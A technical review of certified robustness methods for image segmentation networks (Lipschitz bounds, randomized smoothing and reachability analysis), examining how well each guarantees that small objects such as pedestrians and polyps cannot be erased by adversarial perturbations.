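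Images like this one can lift a mean considerably. Changing 13% of the polyp's pixels uses up the budget of 0.25, and every remaining pixel costs at least as much as the ones already changed. An FNR of 0.95 therefore requires a budget of at least

$$0.25\times\sqrt{0.94/0.13} \approx 0.67,$$

and probably far more, because the pixels with the largest margins come last. Even this minimum is about equal to the published mean of 0.675.

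Massena and colleagues only illustrate the "vanishing attack", which starts from the pixels that the network predicts as polyp. Their illustration shows one group of adjacent polyp pixels, the certified budget for changing 90% of them, and the worst mask that the bound allows at a budget of 0.25. Their test-set numbers for polyps all concern the FNR.

### People in street scenes

On Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues certified the IoU of the class "person", which they describe as particularly difficult because people cover so few pixels.

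| ℓ2 budget | Certified lower bound on "person" IoU | Share of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% | 67% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% | 24% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% | 8% |

They call these values the worst reachable IoU, but there may be no attack that reaches them. The printed formula for the IoU costs omits a factor of $\sqrt2$. If their code omits it too, the bound of 3.83% holds only up to a budget of about 0.071.

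The guaranteed IoU falls fastest at small budgets, and a budget of 0.01 already removes a third of it. To change 1,000 pixels with that budget, an attacker needs pixels whose radii have a root mean square of at most $0.01/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.0003$. Many pixels in these images must therefore have almost no margin. Some of them probably lie along the outlines of people, where the classes' scores are nearly tied even on the clean image.

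The IoU bound also implies a weak bound on erasure. The IoU divides the number of correctly found "person" pixels by a number at least as large as the count of true "person" pixels, so it cannot exceed the share of true pixels that the network finds. At a budget of 0.1, the network still finds at least 3.83% of those pixels, so the FNR is at most 96.17%. At 0.05, the FNR is at most 88.57%. A direct FNR certificate for "person" would be at least as strong, because using part of the budget to create false positives would no longer help the attacker. Computing it would take the same sorting procedure that Massena and colleagues ran for polyps, but they publish no such figure for people.

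At the same budget of 0.1, the certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes is 81.80%. This number and the "person" IoU probably come from the same network, although Massena and colleagues do not say so, because they list only one network configuration and one training temperature for Cityscapes, and both experiments use images of the same size.

A 1,024 by 1,024 image has about 1.05 million pixels, so a certified accuracy of 81.80% allows about 191,000 pixel errors. Even if half of those errors already occur on the clean image, an attacker could erase 19 pedestrians of 50 by 100 pixels each without violating the certificate. Raising the budget to 0.17 lowers the certified accuracy only to 77.34%. Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to degrade slowly, but the guarantee for people has almost disappeared by a budget of 0.1.

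The "person" bound shows that a high certified accuracy is no reason to think pedestrians are protected. It doesn't show that pedestrians are easy to remove, because some of the drop in the bound may come from false detections of people instead of erased ones.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Massena and colleagues trained the same DeepLabV3 architecture on Cityscapes with and without the Lipschitz constraint to measure how much the constraint reduces performance. They trained the constrained version for accuracy alone.

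| Network | Clean pixel accuracy | Clean mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55% |
| Lipschitz-constrained | 92.07% | 51.80% |

The constraint lowers pixel accuracy by 2.3 points and mean IoU by 12.8 points. Mean IoU weights every class equally, however few pixels it covers. The most natural explanation is that most of the loss is in rare and small classes, though the comparison has no breakdown by class.

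The constrained network in this comparison proved too brittle for useful certificates, so the certified figures come from a different network. A network with useful certificates has to give up more clean performance, but Massena and colleagues do not list the clean accuracy or mean IoU of the Cityscapes network they certified. Its clean "person" IoU is 47.37%, but there is no matching figure for the unconstrained network, so the full loss in IoU for this class is unknown.

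### Trading accuracy for margin

Massena and colleagues control this trade-off with the temperature in their training loss, which in effect multiplies the logits by a number $\tau$. Brau and colleagues describe a version that divides by the temperature instead, so that a larger value favours robustness. In the multiplying version, with two classes and a margin of $M$ in favour of the correct one, the loss at a pixel is

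$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{-\tau M}\bigr).$$

For $\tau = 20$, a pixel with a margin of 0.3 has a loss of about 0.0025, so it contributes little to training compared with the pixels that are still wrong. For $\tau = 5$, the loss at the same margin is about 0.20, and it falls to 0.0025 only when the margin reaches 1.2. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the larger margin raises the pixel radius from 0.21 to 0.85. But the network can't enlarge every margin at once, because the constraint limits how sharply its logits can respond to the image. If it uses that capacity on pixels that are already correct, it gets more of the difficult ones wrong.

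Massena and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 20 for Cityscapes and to 5 for the polyps and the pets. Training on Cityscapes therefore rewarded large margins less, which may be one reason the "person" bound falls so quickly. A lower temperature might slow the fall, but it might also reduce the clean IoU, which is where the bound starts.

The only plot of the trade-off is for a small network trained on the pet photographs. It shows mean IoU against the certified budget needed to change at least half of all predictions. Changing the temperature improves one and worsens the other. Because the certified budget counts all pixels equally, the plot can't show what happens to a small class.

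Brau and colleagues describe another way to improve the trade-off, developed for image classification. Their loss gives less reward for a larger margin once an example comfortably exceeds the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other examples. Applied to each pixel, the loss could shift capacity from large stretches of road to the people on it, but classification results do not show whether it would.

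More training data also raises certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points, according to a study that Brau and colleagues cite. Artificially generated images have added up to 8 points. Kvasir-SEG has only 1,000 images, so more data may bring similar gains there, but generated polyp images would need to be realistic and have accurate masks.

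### Training time and running time

After training, the certificates are quick to compute. The prediction and the accuracy certificate for a Cityscapes street scene together take about 0.1 seconds, and running the network on an endoscopy image of a polyp takes about 0.05 seconds. Massena and colleagues call the method compatible with real-time use, but they measured these times on an NVIDIA A100, a processor for data centres. A weaker processor in a car or an endoscopy unit would take longer.

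The IoU certificate needs a more complicated search but is also fast. Massena and colleagues report 38 seconds for the whole Cityscapes test set, or 8 milliseconds per image. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 38 seconds at 8 milliseconds each would cover 4,750 images, nearly all of the 5,000 carefully labelled images in Cityscapes and far more than a normal test set. The 8 milliseconds may also leave out the time to run the network, since the accuracy certificate takes 0.1 seconds. Even if the true figure is several times higher, computing the IoU bound would not take much longer than the prediction itself.

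The extra training time is harder to judge. The speeds Massena and colleagues measured on the pet photographs imply that the constraint added 0.108 seconds per training step with 30 images per batch but only 0.022 seconds with 100. They argue that the constraint adds a fixed amount of time per step, regardless of batch size. If so, something else must have contributed to the low overhead with the larger batch.

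Neither measurement applies directly to the networks with class certificates, which were trained with eight images per batch. Eight polyp images contain as many pixels as 32 pet photographs, which is close to the smaller batch in the timing test. Eight Cityscapes images contain as many pixels as 512 pet photographs, so the constraint probably adds proportionally less time there. The networks for these two datasets are also larger than the one in the timing test, which affects both the ordinary computation and the extra computation needed to keep the layers orthogonal.

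### How far the results carry

The paper first appeared as a preprint in December 2025. An October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues cites it as a paper at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, but Massena's website lists it as a preprint. The tutorial names no other study of Lipschitz-bounded segmentation. The detector study by Lébé and colleagues is not an independent replication, because it shares three authors with this paper and addresses a different task.

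All the class certificates come from one research group and one family of convolutional networks. Each published value is a single number, with no indication of how much retraining the network would change it. This matters most for "person", where the bound is already close to zero and a small change in the margins could noticeably move it. The certificates cover only ℓ2 budgets, and converting them to ℓ∞ gives a tiny budget on images with this many pixels.

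The reliance on averages would be the easiest limitation to fix. The method already computes a bound for every image and can do so for every group of adjacent pixels. Listing the certified erasure radius of each polyp and pedestrian, sorted by object size, would show how many objects have a useful guarantee and whether the small ones have any. This would require no new training and very little computation.

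A certificate also depends on the program that computes it, and Brau and colleagues explain why that program should be checked independently. The proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Some programs also estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large.

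A formal analysis of GloRo, a certified image classifier, found exploitable errors of this general kind in its reference code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded more often than the certificate allowed. Massena and colleagues use orthogonal layers, so they don't need to estimate each Lipschitz constant after training, though rounding can still make a layer slightly less than orthogonal.

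## Statistical certificates from random noise

The Lipschitz certificate works only for networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, but randomized smoothing works with an ordinary segmentation network. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, takes a vote at each pixel, and derives a certificate from how clear the vote is. This takes far more computing time than the Lipschitz certificate, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

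Fischer, Baader and Vechev adapted randomized smoothing to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). Later papers extend their algorithm, SegCertify, or use it as a baseline.

### A vote over noisy copies

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image $x$. If $f(x)_\omega$ now stands for the class that the network predicts at pixel $\omega$, the probability that it predicts class $k$ on a noisy copy is

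$$p^k_\omega(x) = \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[f(x+\eta)_\omega = k\bigr].$$

The smoothed model predicts the class with the highest probability. SegCertify adds a threshold $\tau$ of more than one half. It outputs a class only if the probability exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. All pixels where it does output a class share one certified ℓ2 radius,

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

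where $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.75$ that value is 0.674, so noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ gives $R \approx 0.17$. Raising $\tau$ to 0.95 gives $R \approx 0.41$ with the same noise.

The formula works because a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote cannot change much. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, restate the underlying theorem, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved for image classification in 2019. In the worst case, the copies that the network labels "person" all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards the other side. A class with probability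 $p$ then still keeps

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\bigr).$$

Suppose 80% of noisy copies give "person" at some pixel. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of norm 0.15 can reduce this to about 60%, which is still a majority. If a class's share at a pixel exceeds the threshold $\tau$, any perturbation shorter than $R$ leaves that share above half.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ typically changes each value by about 50 grey levels. Over a full Cityscapes frame, the noise has an ℓ2 norm about 3,700 times the certified radius of 0.17. The network has to recognise people despite this noise, so its developers usually train it on noisy images.

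### Testing two million pixels at once

SegCertify estimates the probabilities because they can't be computed exactly. It first uses a small batch of noisy copies, ten in several of the experiments, to pick a candidate class for each pixel. It then counts the votes for that class in a second, independent batch of $n$ copies. For each pixel, it computes how likely the candidate would be to get at least that many votes if its true probability were only $\tau$. If that is unlikely enough, it certifies the pixel.

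With $n = 100$, $\tau = 0.75$ and an allowed error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$, a pixel needs 89 votes. But a full Cityscapes frame has about 2.1 million pixels, so an error rate of 0.001 per pixel could produce up to 2,100 false certificates in one image. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 98 votes.

SegCertify uses a less strict variant, the Holm correction. It sorts the pixels from the clearest vote to the least clear and divides $\alpha$ only by the number of pixels still to be tested. In this example, once about 77% of the frame has passed with 98 votes or more, 97 votes are enough for the rest. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every certificate in the image is correct. The error probability applies to each image separately, so certifying 1,000 video frames with $\alpha = 0.001$ produces, on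 average, at most one frame with any false certificates.

### What certified pixels say about erasure

Let $S_c$ be the pixels where class $c$ wins the vote on the clean image, and let $C_c$ be those that SegCertify certifies. No perturbation shorter than $R$ can change the winner at any pixel in $C_c$, so the erased share obeys

$$e_c(\delta) \le 1 - \frac{|C_c|}{|S_c|}.$$

A single certified pixel therefore rules out complete erasure, but an attacker may still erase all the others. If SegCertify certifies 4,000 of a pedestrian's 5,000 pixels, an attacker can erase at most 20% of the pedestrian.

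$S_c$ has to include the pixels where SegCertify abstains. If it included only the pixels with a certified class, the erased share would always be zero, however few those pixels were.

If complete erasure is the only concern, testing every pixel is unnecessary. One could use the first batch of noisy copies to choose the most promising "person" pixel and test only that one, which requires no correction for multiple tests. If all 100 copies in the second batch label it "person", the probability of that label under noise is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ is about 0.375 instead of 0.17. If all of 10,000 copies did, the radius would be about 0.80.

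The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. A much smaller perturbation might still remove the pedestrian from the original network's output, so a system benefits from the guarantee only if it runs the vote on every frame.

Even the smoothed model's output can change within the radius, because an attack can cause abstentions. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, state the theorem as if the abstaining model's output stayed the same. The argument above proves only that the winning class keeps more than half of the votes. Suppose "person" has 76% of the votes at a pixel, just above the threshold of 75%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of norm 0.1 could lower this to 62%, and SegCertify would abstain if it ran on the perturbed image. To stay above 75% under every perturbation of norm below 0.17, "person"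 needs about 91% on the clean image.

However, the attacker cannot make SegCertify output a different class there. If "person" wins the vote on the clean image, "road" has at most half of the votes. A perturbation shorter than $R$ can raise the share of "road" to at most $\tau$, and SegCertify outputs a class only above $\tau$. Apart from statistical errors, this holds for every pixel in $S_c$, including those without a certificate. An attacker within the budget can therefore make SegCertify abstain on a whole pedestrian, but cannot make it label the pedestrian as road. A car that treats abstentions as possible obstacles would still brake, while one that ignores them could hit the pedestrian.

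### Where the model abstains

Anani and colleagues ran SegCertify on 200 Cityscapes images, using a network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. They report averages over pixels and over classes, with "person" and "road" weighted equally in the class averages.

| $\sigma$ | $\tau$ | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Class-averaged certified accuracy | Abstentions | Class-averaged abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
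| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 89% | 65% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 81% | 51% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 41% | 11% | 26% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 86% | 59% | 12% | 31% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 76% | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 36% | 9% | 39% | 51% |

At a radius of 0.17, SegCertify abstains on 7% of all pixels but on an average of 21% of the pixels in each class, so abstentions must be concentrated in rarer classes. If abstentions count as misses, the false negative rate averaged over the classes is at most 35% at that radius. But six of the 19 classes could have no protection at all if 95% of each of the other 13 were certified, and "person" might be one of the six. Anani and colleagues plot results for each Cityscapes class, but only as differences between their method and SegCertify, so the plot does not show what share of "person" either method certifies.

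Abstentions also cluster along the borders between classes. In a separate analysis of 100 images, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of the pixels near a border and 5.1% of the others. Small objects are at a disadvantage because more of their area lies near an edge. If "near" means within ten pixels, about half of a 50-by-100-pixel pedestrian is border, and these rates would give abstentions on about 12.5% of the pedestrian. A person less than 20 pixels wide is all border, which raises the figure to 19.3%. The real rates for people may be higher, since these are averages over all classes. Anani and colleagues list "building" with "person" as one of the sets of classes that the network most often confuses at abstained pixels in Cityscapes.

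The table also shows that, for this network, raising the threshold increases the radius with less loss of accuracy than adding noise. With $\tau = 0.95$ and the original noise, the radius is 0.41 and accuracy is 86%. Doubling the noise at $\tau = 0.75$ gives a smaller radius, 0.34, and an accuracy of only 41%. However, a higher threshold needs more copies, which take longer to process, and Anani and colleagues used 500 instead of 100. In the quarter-size Cityscapes experiments in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, going from a radius of 0.22 to 0.52 at the same noise level lowered accuracy only from 84% to 83%, but raised the time per image from 70 to 231 seconds.

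### Falling back to coarser classes

Suppose the model labels one pixel "person" in 45% of the noisy copies, "rider" in 40% and "road" in 15%. No class reaches 75%, so SegCertify abstains, even though the pixel is labelled as some kind of human in 85% of the copies. To use this partial agreement, Anani and colleagues arrange the classes in a hierarchy. In their Cityscapes hierarchy, "person" and "rider" belong to "human", while "person" and "building" both belong to the broader group "obstacle".

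The algorithm uses the first batch of copies to measure how close the two leading classes are at each pixel, and assigns coarser levels to pixels where they are closer. It then replaces each prediction in the second batch with the group that contains it at that level, and runs the same test as SegCertify. The first batch has to be separate because choosing the level from the votes under test would bias the result.

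If a pixel is certified as "human", an attacker may still change its label from "person" to "rider", but not to "road". The change to "rider" still erases "person", which matters little to a car deciding whether to brake but could matter to one predicting how fast the person will move. A pixel certified only as "obstacle" has a weaker guarantee, because an attacker may change "person" to "building". Anani and colleagues argue that knowing whether an area is drivable is more useful than an abstention. That is true for deciding whether to drive there, but a planner that mistakes a pedestrian for a wall will not account for the pedestrian stepping into the road.

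The system also has to count votes by group when it makes its prediction. After an attack, a pixel certified as "human" might get 30% of its votes for "person", 25% for "rider" and 45% for "road". The "human" group still wins with 55%, as the certificate guarantees, but an ordinary vote over the original classes would return "road".

At a radius of 0.17 on Cityscapes, the hierarchy reduces abstentions from 7% to 5% of pixels, and from 21% to 16% in the class average. Near borders they fall from 19.3% to 13.7%. Anani and colleagues also measure how specific the certified labels are, with a score that gives full credit for an original class and less for a group. A correct "human" label covering two of 19 classes earns

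$$1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 19} \approx 0.76.$$

The average score rises only from 0.89 to 0.90. Neither result separates the pedestrians that gained the label "human" from those that gained only "obstacle", which is the distinction that matters for erasure.

### One perturbation for all pixels

SegCertify certifies each pixel as if the attacker could design a separate perturbation for it, but the attacker has to fool all the pixels with a single perturbed image. In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first released in 2021), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues derived a certificate from this restriction. If two predictions depend on separate parts of the input, the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them.

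The collective certificate was tested on graphs, where a model classifies each node using its neighbours. On the Citeseer citation network, it raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. This gain depends on each prediction using only a small part of the graph, whereas in many segmentation networks every pixel's prediction depends at least slightly on the whole image.

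Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extended the idea to such networks by varying the noise across the image. They divide the image into a grid. To predict the pixels in one cell, they add little noise to that cell and more noise to cells farther away. They keep only the votes for that cell's pixels and assemble the full mask from all cells.

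Let $b_d$ be the squared change to input value $d$, and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of its noise. A pixel whose winning class has probability $q$ is safe as long as

$$\sum_d \frac{b_d}{s_d^2} < \bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q)\bigr)^2 .$$

Changes in distant cells have less weight because the noise there is stronger. A linear program then finds the division of the total budget $\varepsilon^2$ that violates the most of these conditions at once.

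For example, suppose an image has one pedestrian in each of two cells, and $q = 0.95$ at every pixel. Each pedestrian's pixels are classified with noise of 0.15 in their own cell and 1.0 in the other. Erasing one pedestrian takes a perturbation of norm 0.247, and erasing both takes 0.345. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker could erase either pedestrian but not both, so the class "person" cannot disappear from the image. If the noise were 0.15 in both cells, a single perturbation of norm 0.247 could break all the certificates, and considering the pixels jointly would gain nothing.

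The method accepts any set of target pixels, including those of a single class. It helps little when the class is one small object, because pixels in the same cell share the same noise and the attacker can use the whole budget against them. The Cityscapes experiments divided half-size images into a grid of four by six cells, each about 171 by 128 pixels. A pedestrian of 50 by 100 pixels in the full-size image would fit into one cell.

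The published gains are mixed. On PASCAL VOC, with noise between 0.15 and 1.0, separate certificates reached budgets of at most 0.45, while the linear program extended this to 1.15. But the localized method needed 15 sets of noisy copies, one for each grid cell. With the same total number of copies, SegCertify did better over most of the range, and the localized method kept an advantage only for some of the more accurate models.

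On Cityscapes, the localized method beat SegCertify only for models with a mean IoU of 0.21 or less, even though it used 24 times as many noisy copies. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the network may rely too much on distant parts of the image, that the grid may not match the parts it relies on, or that training with uniform noise may have hurt the result. The calculation is also slow. Massena and colleagues cite a runtime of 1,204 seconds (about 20 minutes) for one Cityscapes image with 153,600 noisy copies.

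### Removing the noise first

Laousy and colleagues address the loss of accuracy under noise by cleaning each noisy copy before segmenting it. They use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. The generator and the segmentation network together are treated as one base model, so the certificate remains valid without a new proof. Neither part needs special training.

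They combined an existing generator with a large transformer network and compared this combination with SegCertify on a convolutional network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. Both methods used $\tau = 0.75$ and 100 copies on Cityscapes.

| ℓ2 radius | SegCertify: accuracy / mean IoU | With denoising: accuracy / mean IoU | Abstentions with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 88% / 0.59 | 77% / 0.41 | 24% |
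| 0.34 | 34% / 0.06 | 65% / 0.28 | 36% |
| 0.67 | 6% / 0.00 | 47% / 0.15 | 53% |

Denoising lowers accuracy at the smallest radius and raises it at the larger ones. The comparison at the larger radii favours denoising, because the SegCertify network was tested with two or four times as much noise as it had trained on. Anani and colleagues got 86% accuracy at the larger radius of 0.41 by raising $\tau$ to 0.95 and keeping the noise at 0.25. Their test images differ, but the gap to 65% is large. Reaching a radius of 0.67 this way would take a lot of computation, since at least 5,800 copies would have to agree at a pixel before its certificate could pass the correction for a full frame.

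Denoising may itself remove small objects. The generator accepts only 256 by 256 pixel images, so Laousy and colleagues shrink each Cityscapes frame to an eighth of its width and a quarter of its height, then enlarge it after denoising. A pedestrian of 50 by 100 pixels shrinks to about 6 by 25, and one of 5 by 10 would be less than a pixel wide. Laousy and colleagues identify the resizing as the method's main limitation.

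They also tried removing the noise over many steps instead of one. In an example from Pascal-Context, a dataset of everyday scenes, this made a flower pot and a person reading disappear. If the generator did this consistently, the vote would go to whatever replaced the person, and SegCertify could issue a valid certificate for that wrong class. The table shows results for single-step denoising, which kept these objects and was more accurate.

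### Speed and accuracy against the Lipschitz bound

Massena and colleagues compared SegCertify with their Lipschitz certificates on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They counted abstentions as errors.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Network runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
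| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify reaches a higher accuracy at both budgets but takes about 600 times as long. Its accuracies come from an unconstrained network tested on 100 images, while the Lipschitz network's come from the whole test set.

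The multiple-testing correction explains why SegCertify does so badly with 60 copies. Even if all 60 agree, the correction for a million pixels allows a threshold of at most 0.707. A radius of 0.17 then requires noise of at least 0.31. The smallest sufficient noise level that Massena and colleagues tried was 0.4, which made their network much less accurate. With 120 copies, the threshold can rise to 0.84, and noise of 0.2 is enough.

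The factor of 600 probably depends heavily on the implementation. Going from 60 to 120 copies added only three seconds, so most of the minute must go to something other than running the network. Massena and colleagues say the statistical test at each pixel takes a large part of the time. But with 120 copies there are only 121 possible vote counts, so a program could compute the test result once for each count and look it up for every pixel. The small increases in the table suggest that the network runs take roughly 6 to 14 seconds. That would still be about 60 to 140 times as long as the Lipschitz method takes, and too slow for a moving car.

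Massena and colleagues compared the two certificates on the same Lipschitz network, using the pet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels and a budget of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to certify a higher pixel accuracy than the Lipschitz bound, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower. Its higher result means that the network is more robust than the Lipschitz certificate can prove.

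All these comparisons use pixel accuracy. Massena and colleagues publish certificates for "person" and for polyps only with the Lipschitz bound, so the two methods cannot be compared on any class. SegCertify already produces a map of certified classes for every image, so counting the certified "person" pixels in each map would give the missing figures without running the network again.

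## Computing the set of reachable segmentations

Reachability analysis, a method from formal verification, takes the set of images the attacker may submit and passes the whole set through the network, layer by layer. It uses the network's actual weights and produces a set that contains every possible array of logits, from which one can list the classes each pixel can take. The Lipschitz certificate also encloses every output an attacker could produce, but it uses a ball whose size depends on a constant that has to hold for all images. Reachability analysis needs neither a special network nor added noise, but it takes so much computation that it has so far been limited to small images.

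### Pushing a set of images through the layers

No computer can process infinitely many images one by one, so the set needs a compact description. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present the latest version of the Neural Network Verification tool (NNV), which uses star sets:

$$\Theta = \Bigl\{\,a + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q\,\Bigr\}.$$

The anchor $a$ is an image, each generator $v_i$ is a direction of change, and linear inequalities limit the coefficients $\alpha_i$. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$, the anchor is the original image, every pixel value has its own generator, and each $\alpha_i$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Linear inequalities can only approximate an ℓ2 ball because its boundary is curved.

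Convolutions and average pooling compute weighted sums, so the tool can handle them exactly by applying them to the anchor and the generators and leaving the inequalities unchanged. The ReLU, an operation between layers that replaces negative values with zero, is easy to handle if a value $z$ is positive for every image in the set or negative for every image. If $z$ can have either sign, an exact analysis has to treat the two cases separately, and $n$ such values can produce up to $2^n$ cases.

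The usual way out is to over-approximate. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values that $z$ can take. The tool replaces the ReLU's output with a new variable $\beta$ and requires only that

$$\beta \ge 0,\qquad \beta \ge z,\qquad \beta \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

*Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) gives an example in which $z = -1+\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between $-2$ and 2, so $z$ runs from $-3$ to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the true output is 0, but the inequalities allow any value up to 0.75. The analysis of later layers has to treat these extra values as ones the attacker could produce.

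### Reading erasure off the output set

At the end, each class has a range of possible logits at each pixel. A class is impossible at a pixel if its highest logit is below the lowest logit of some other class. Suppose that at a pixel on a pedestrian's coat, "person" ranges from 3.6 to 4.5, "building" ranges from 2.9 to 3.5, and all other classes stay below 2. Then "person" is the only possible class, so no image in the set can erase the pedestrian completely.

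An attacker cannot change the pixels of $S_c$ where $c$ is the only possible class, so these pixels also limit partial erasure, as SegCertify's certified pixels do.

Comparing logit ranges can fail to identify safe pixels. If brightening the image raises the "person" and "building" logits by the same amount, their ranges may overlap even though the "person" logit is always 0.3 higher. A star set records which coefficients the two logits share, so minimising their difference directly gives 0.3.

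If the analysis finds no safe pixel, erasure may still be impossible. The approximation may include classes that no perturbed image produces, and even if every pixel can change, different pixels may require different images. Searching for a single image that changes them all is much harder than checking each pixel separately.

Reachability can sometimes prove erasure as well. If $c$ is impossible at every pixel of $S_c$, every image in the set erases the class. This can't happen with a norm ball, because it contains the original image, but it can with a set in which every image is darkened by some minimum amount.

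### First results on handwritten digits

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended reachability analysis to segmentation. It added support for the layers that enlarge a coarse feature map to a full mask, and it reduced the computation needed to find $l$ and $u$. Each bound normally requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The user chooses what share of these programs to solve, and the tool uses coarser bounds for the rest.

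The test images were small. *Benchmark*, by Pal, Lee and Johnson, reuses several of the networks, which label handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels (MNIST) or 64 by 84 pixels (M2NIST, with up to three digits per image). Its perturbations darken pixels brighter than 150 (out of 255) by at most one grey level.

The main measure, the robustness value, is the percentage of all pixels whose class provably stays the same. Like pixel accuracy, it can be high even when a class is erased. An M2NIST image has 5,376 pixels, so a robustness value of 99% leaves 53 pixels without a guarantee, enough to contain a thin digit. Tran and colleagues also used a robust version of IoU. Pal and colleagues define it as an average over classes, so losing a digit lowers it more. With ten digit classes and a background class, losing one class completely lowers a perfect score by about nine points.

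Tran and colleagues found that networks with average pooling, transposed convolutions (which enlarge their input while computing weighted sums) and few ReLU layers could be accurate, more robust and easier to verify. This is partly because these choices leave fewer places where the analysis has to approximate.

### Why larger images are so expensive

Stuart and Duggirala verified a network that finds kidneys in three-dimensional medical scans. They shrank the scans from 128 to 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per side, which still left about 460,000 ReLU operations. Each operation may need two linear programs. Each undecided ReLU also adds a variable and three inequalities to all later programs, and its approximation error carries into the next layers.

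These programs ran in parallel on a 32-core processor, and the convolutions ran on a graphics card. The easiest cases took 44 minutes. One small patch with three free coefficients took 159 hours, and the set grew from three generators to 1,118. Patches with five coefficients did not finish within a week.

The time and memory needed for verification depend on more than the number of free coefficients. Beam hardening, an X-ray distortion that darkens the middle of a scan, needs just one, yet verification took between 15 and 83 hours when its strength varied only between 50 and 51 grey levels. When it varied between 50 and 150, the computer ran out of memory, probably because many more ReLUs became undecided.

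The finished runs give a class guarantee. Stuart and Duggirala count every voxel that might change in either direction, and the total was never more than about a third of the kidney's size. Even if all of these voxels belonged to the kidney, at least about two thirds of it would keep its label for every image in the set. But the sets are narrow. The patches, for example, take only intensities from 100 to 102, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who paints the same patch black.

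Full-size scans of 512 voxels per side have 4,096 times as many voxels as the ones in these tests. Street scenes are also far too large. For a 720 by 960 colour image with 12 classes, an ℓ∞ ball needs about 2.1 million generators, and each can affect 8.3 million logits. Storing every generator's effect on every logit at four bytes per number would take about 69 terabytes, not counting the variables that ReLUs add.

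### Estimating the set from samples

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, ran two deterministic verifiers on larger segmentation networks, and both ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB. Their alternative method draws random images from the perturbation set, runs the network on each, and builds a set that contains nearly all the outputs. It treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture.

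The statistical tool is conformal inference, which turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. In the simplest version, a first batch of random images gives each logit $k$ a centre $m_k$ and a typical spread $s_k$. A second batch of $m$ images then serves for calibration. Each of these images, with logits $y$, gets one score, the largest deviation of any logit in units of its spread:

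$$R = \max_k \frac{|y_k - m_k|}{s_k}.$$

The method takes the $\ell$-th smallest score, $R_{(\ell)}$, and allows every logit to move by at most $s_k R_{(\ell)}$ from its centre. Because the score is a maximum over all logits, the bound holds for the whole mask at once and needs no correction for testing many pixels.

Two probabilities describe the guarantee. The coverage is the chance that the output for a new random image lies inside the set. The confidence is the chance that the calibration sample was good enough for this coverage to hold. With 8,000 calibration images and the second-largest score as the limit, the coverage is 0.999 and the confidence is 0.997. If the set missed more than 0.1% of images, one would expect more than eight of the 8,000 to fall outside it, and the chance of seeing at most one outside would be about 0.3%.

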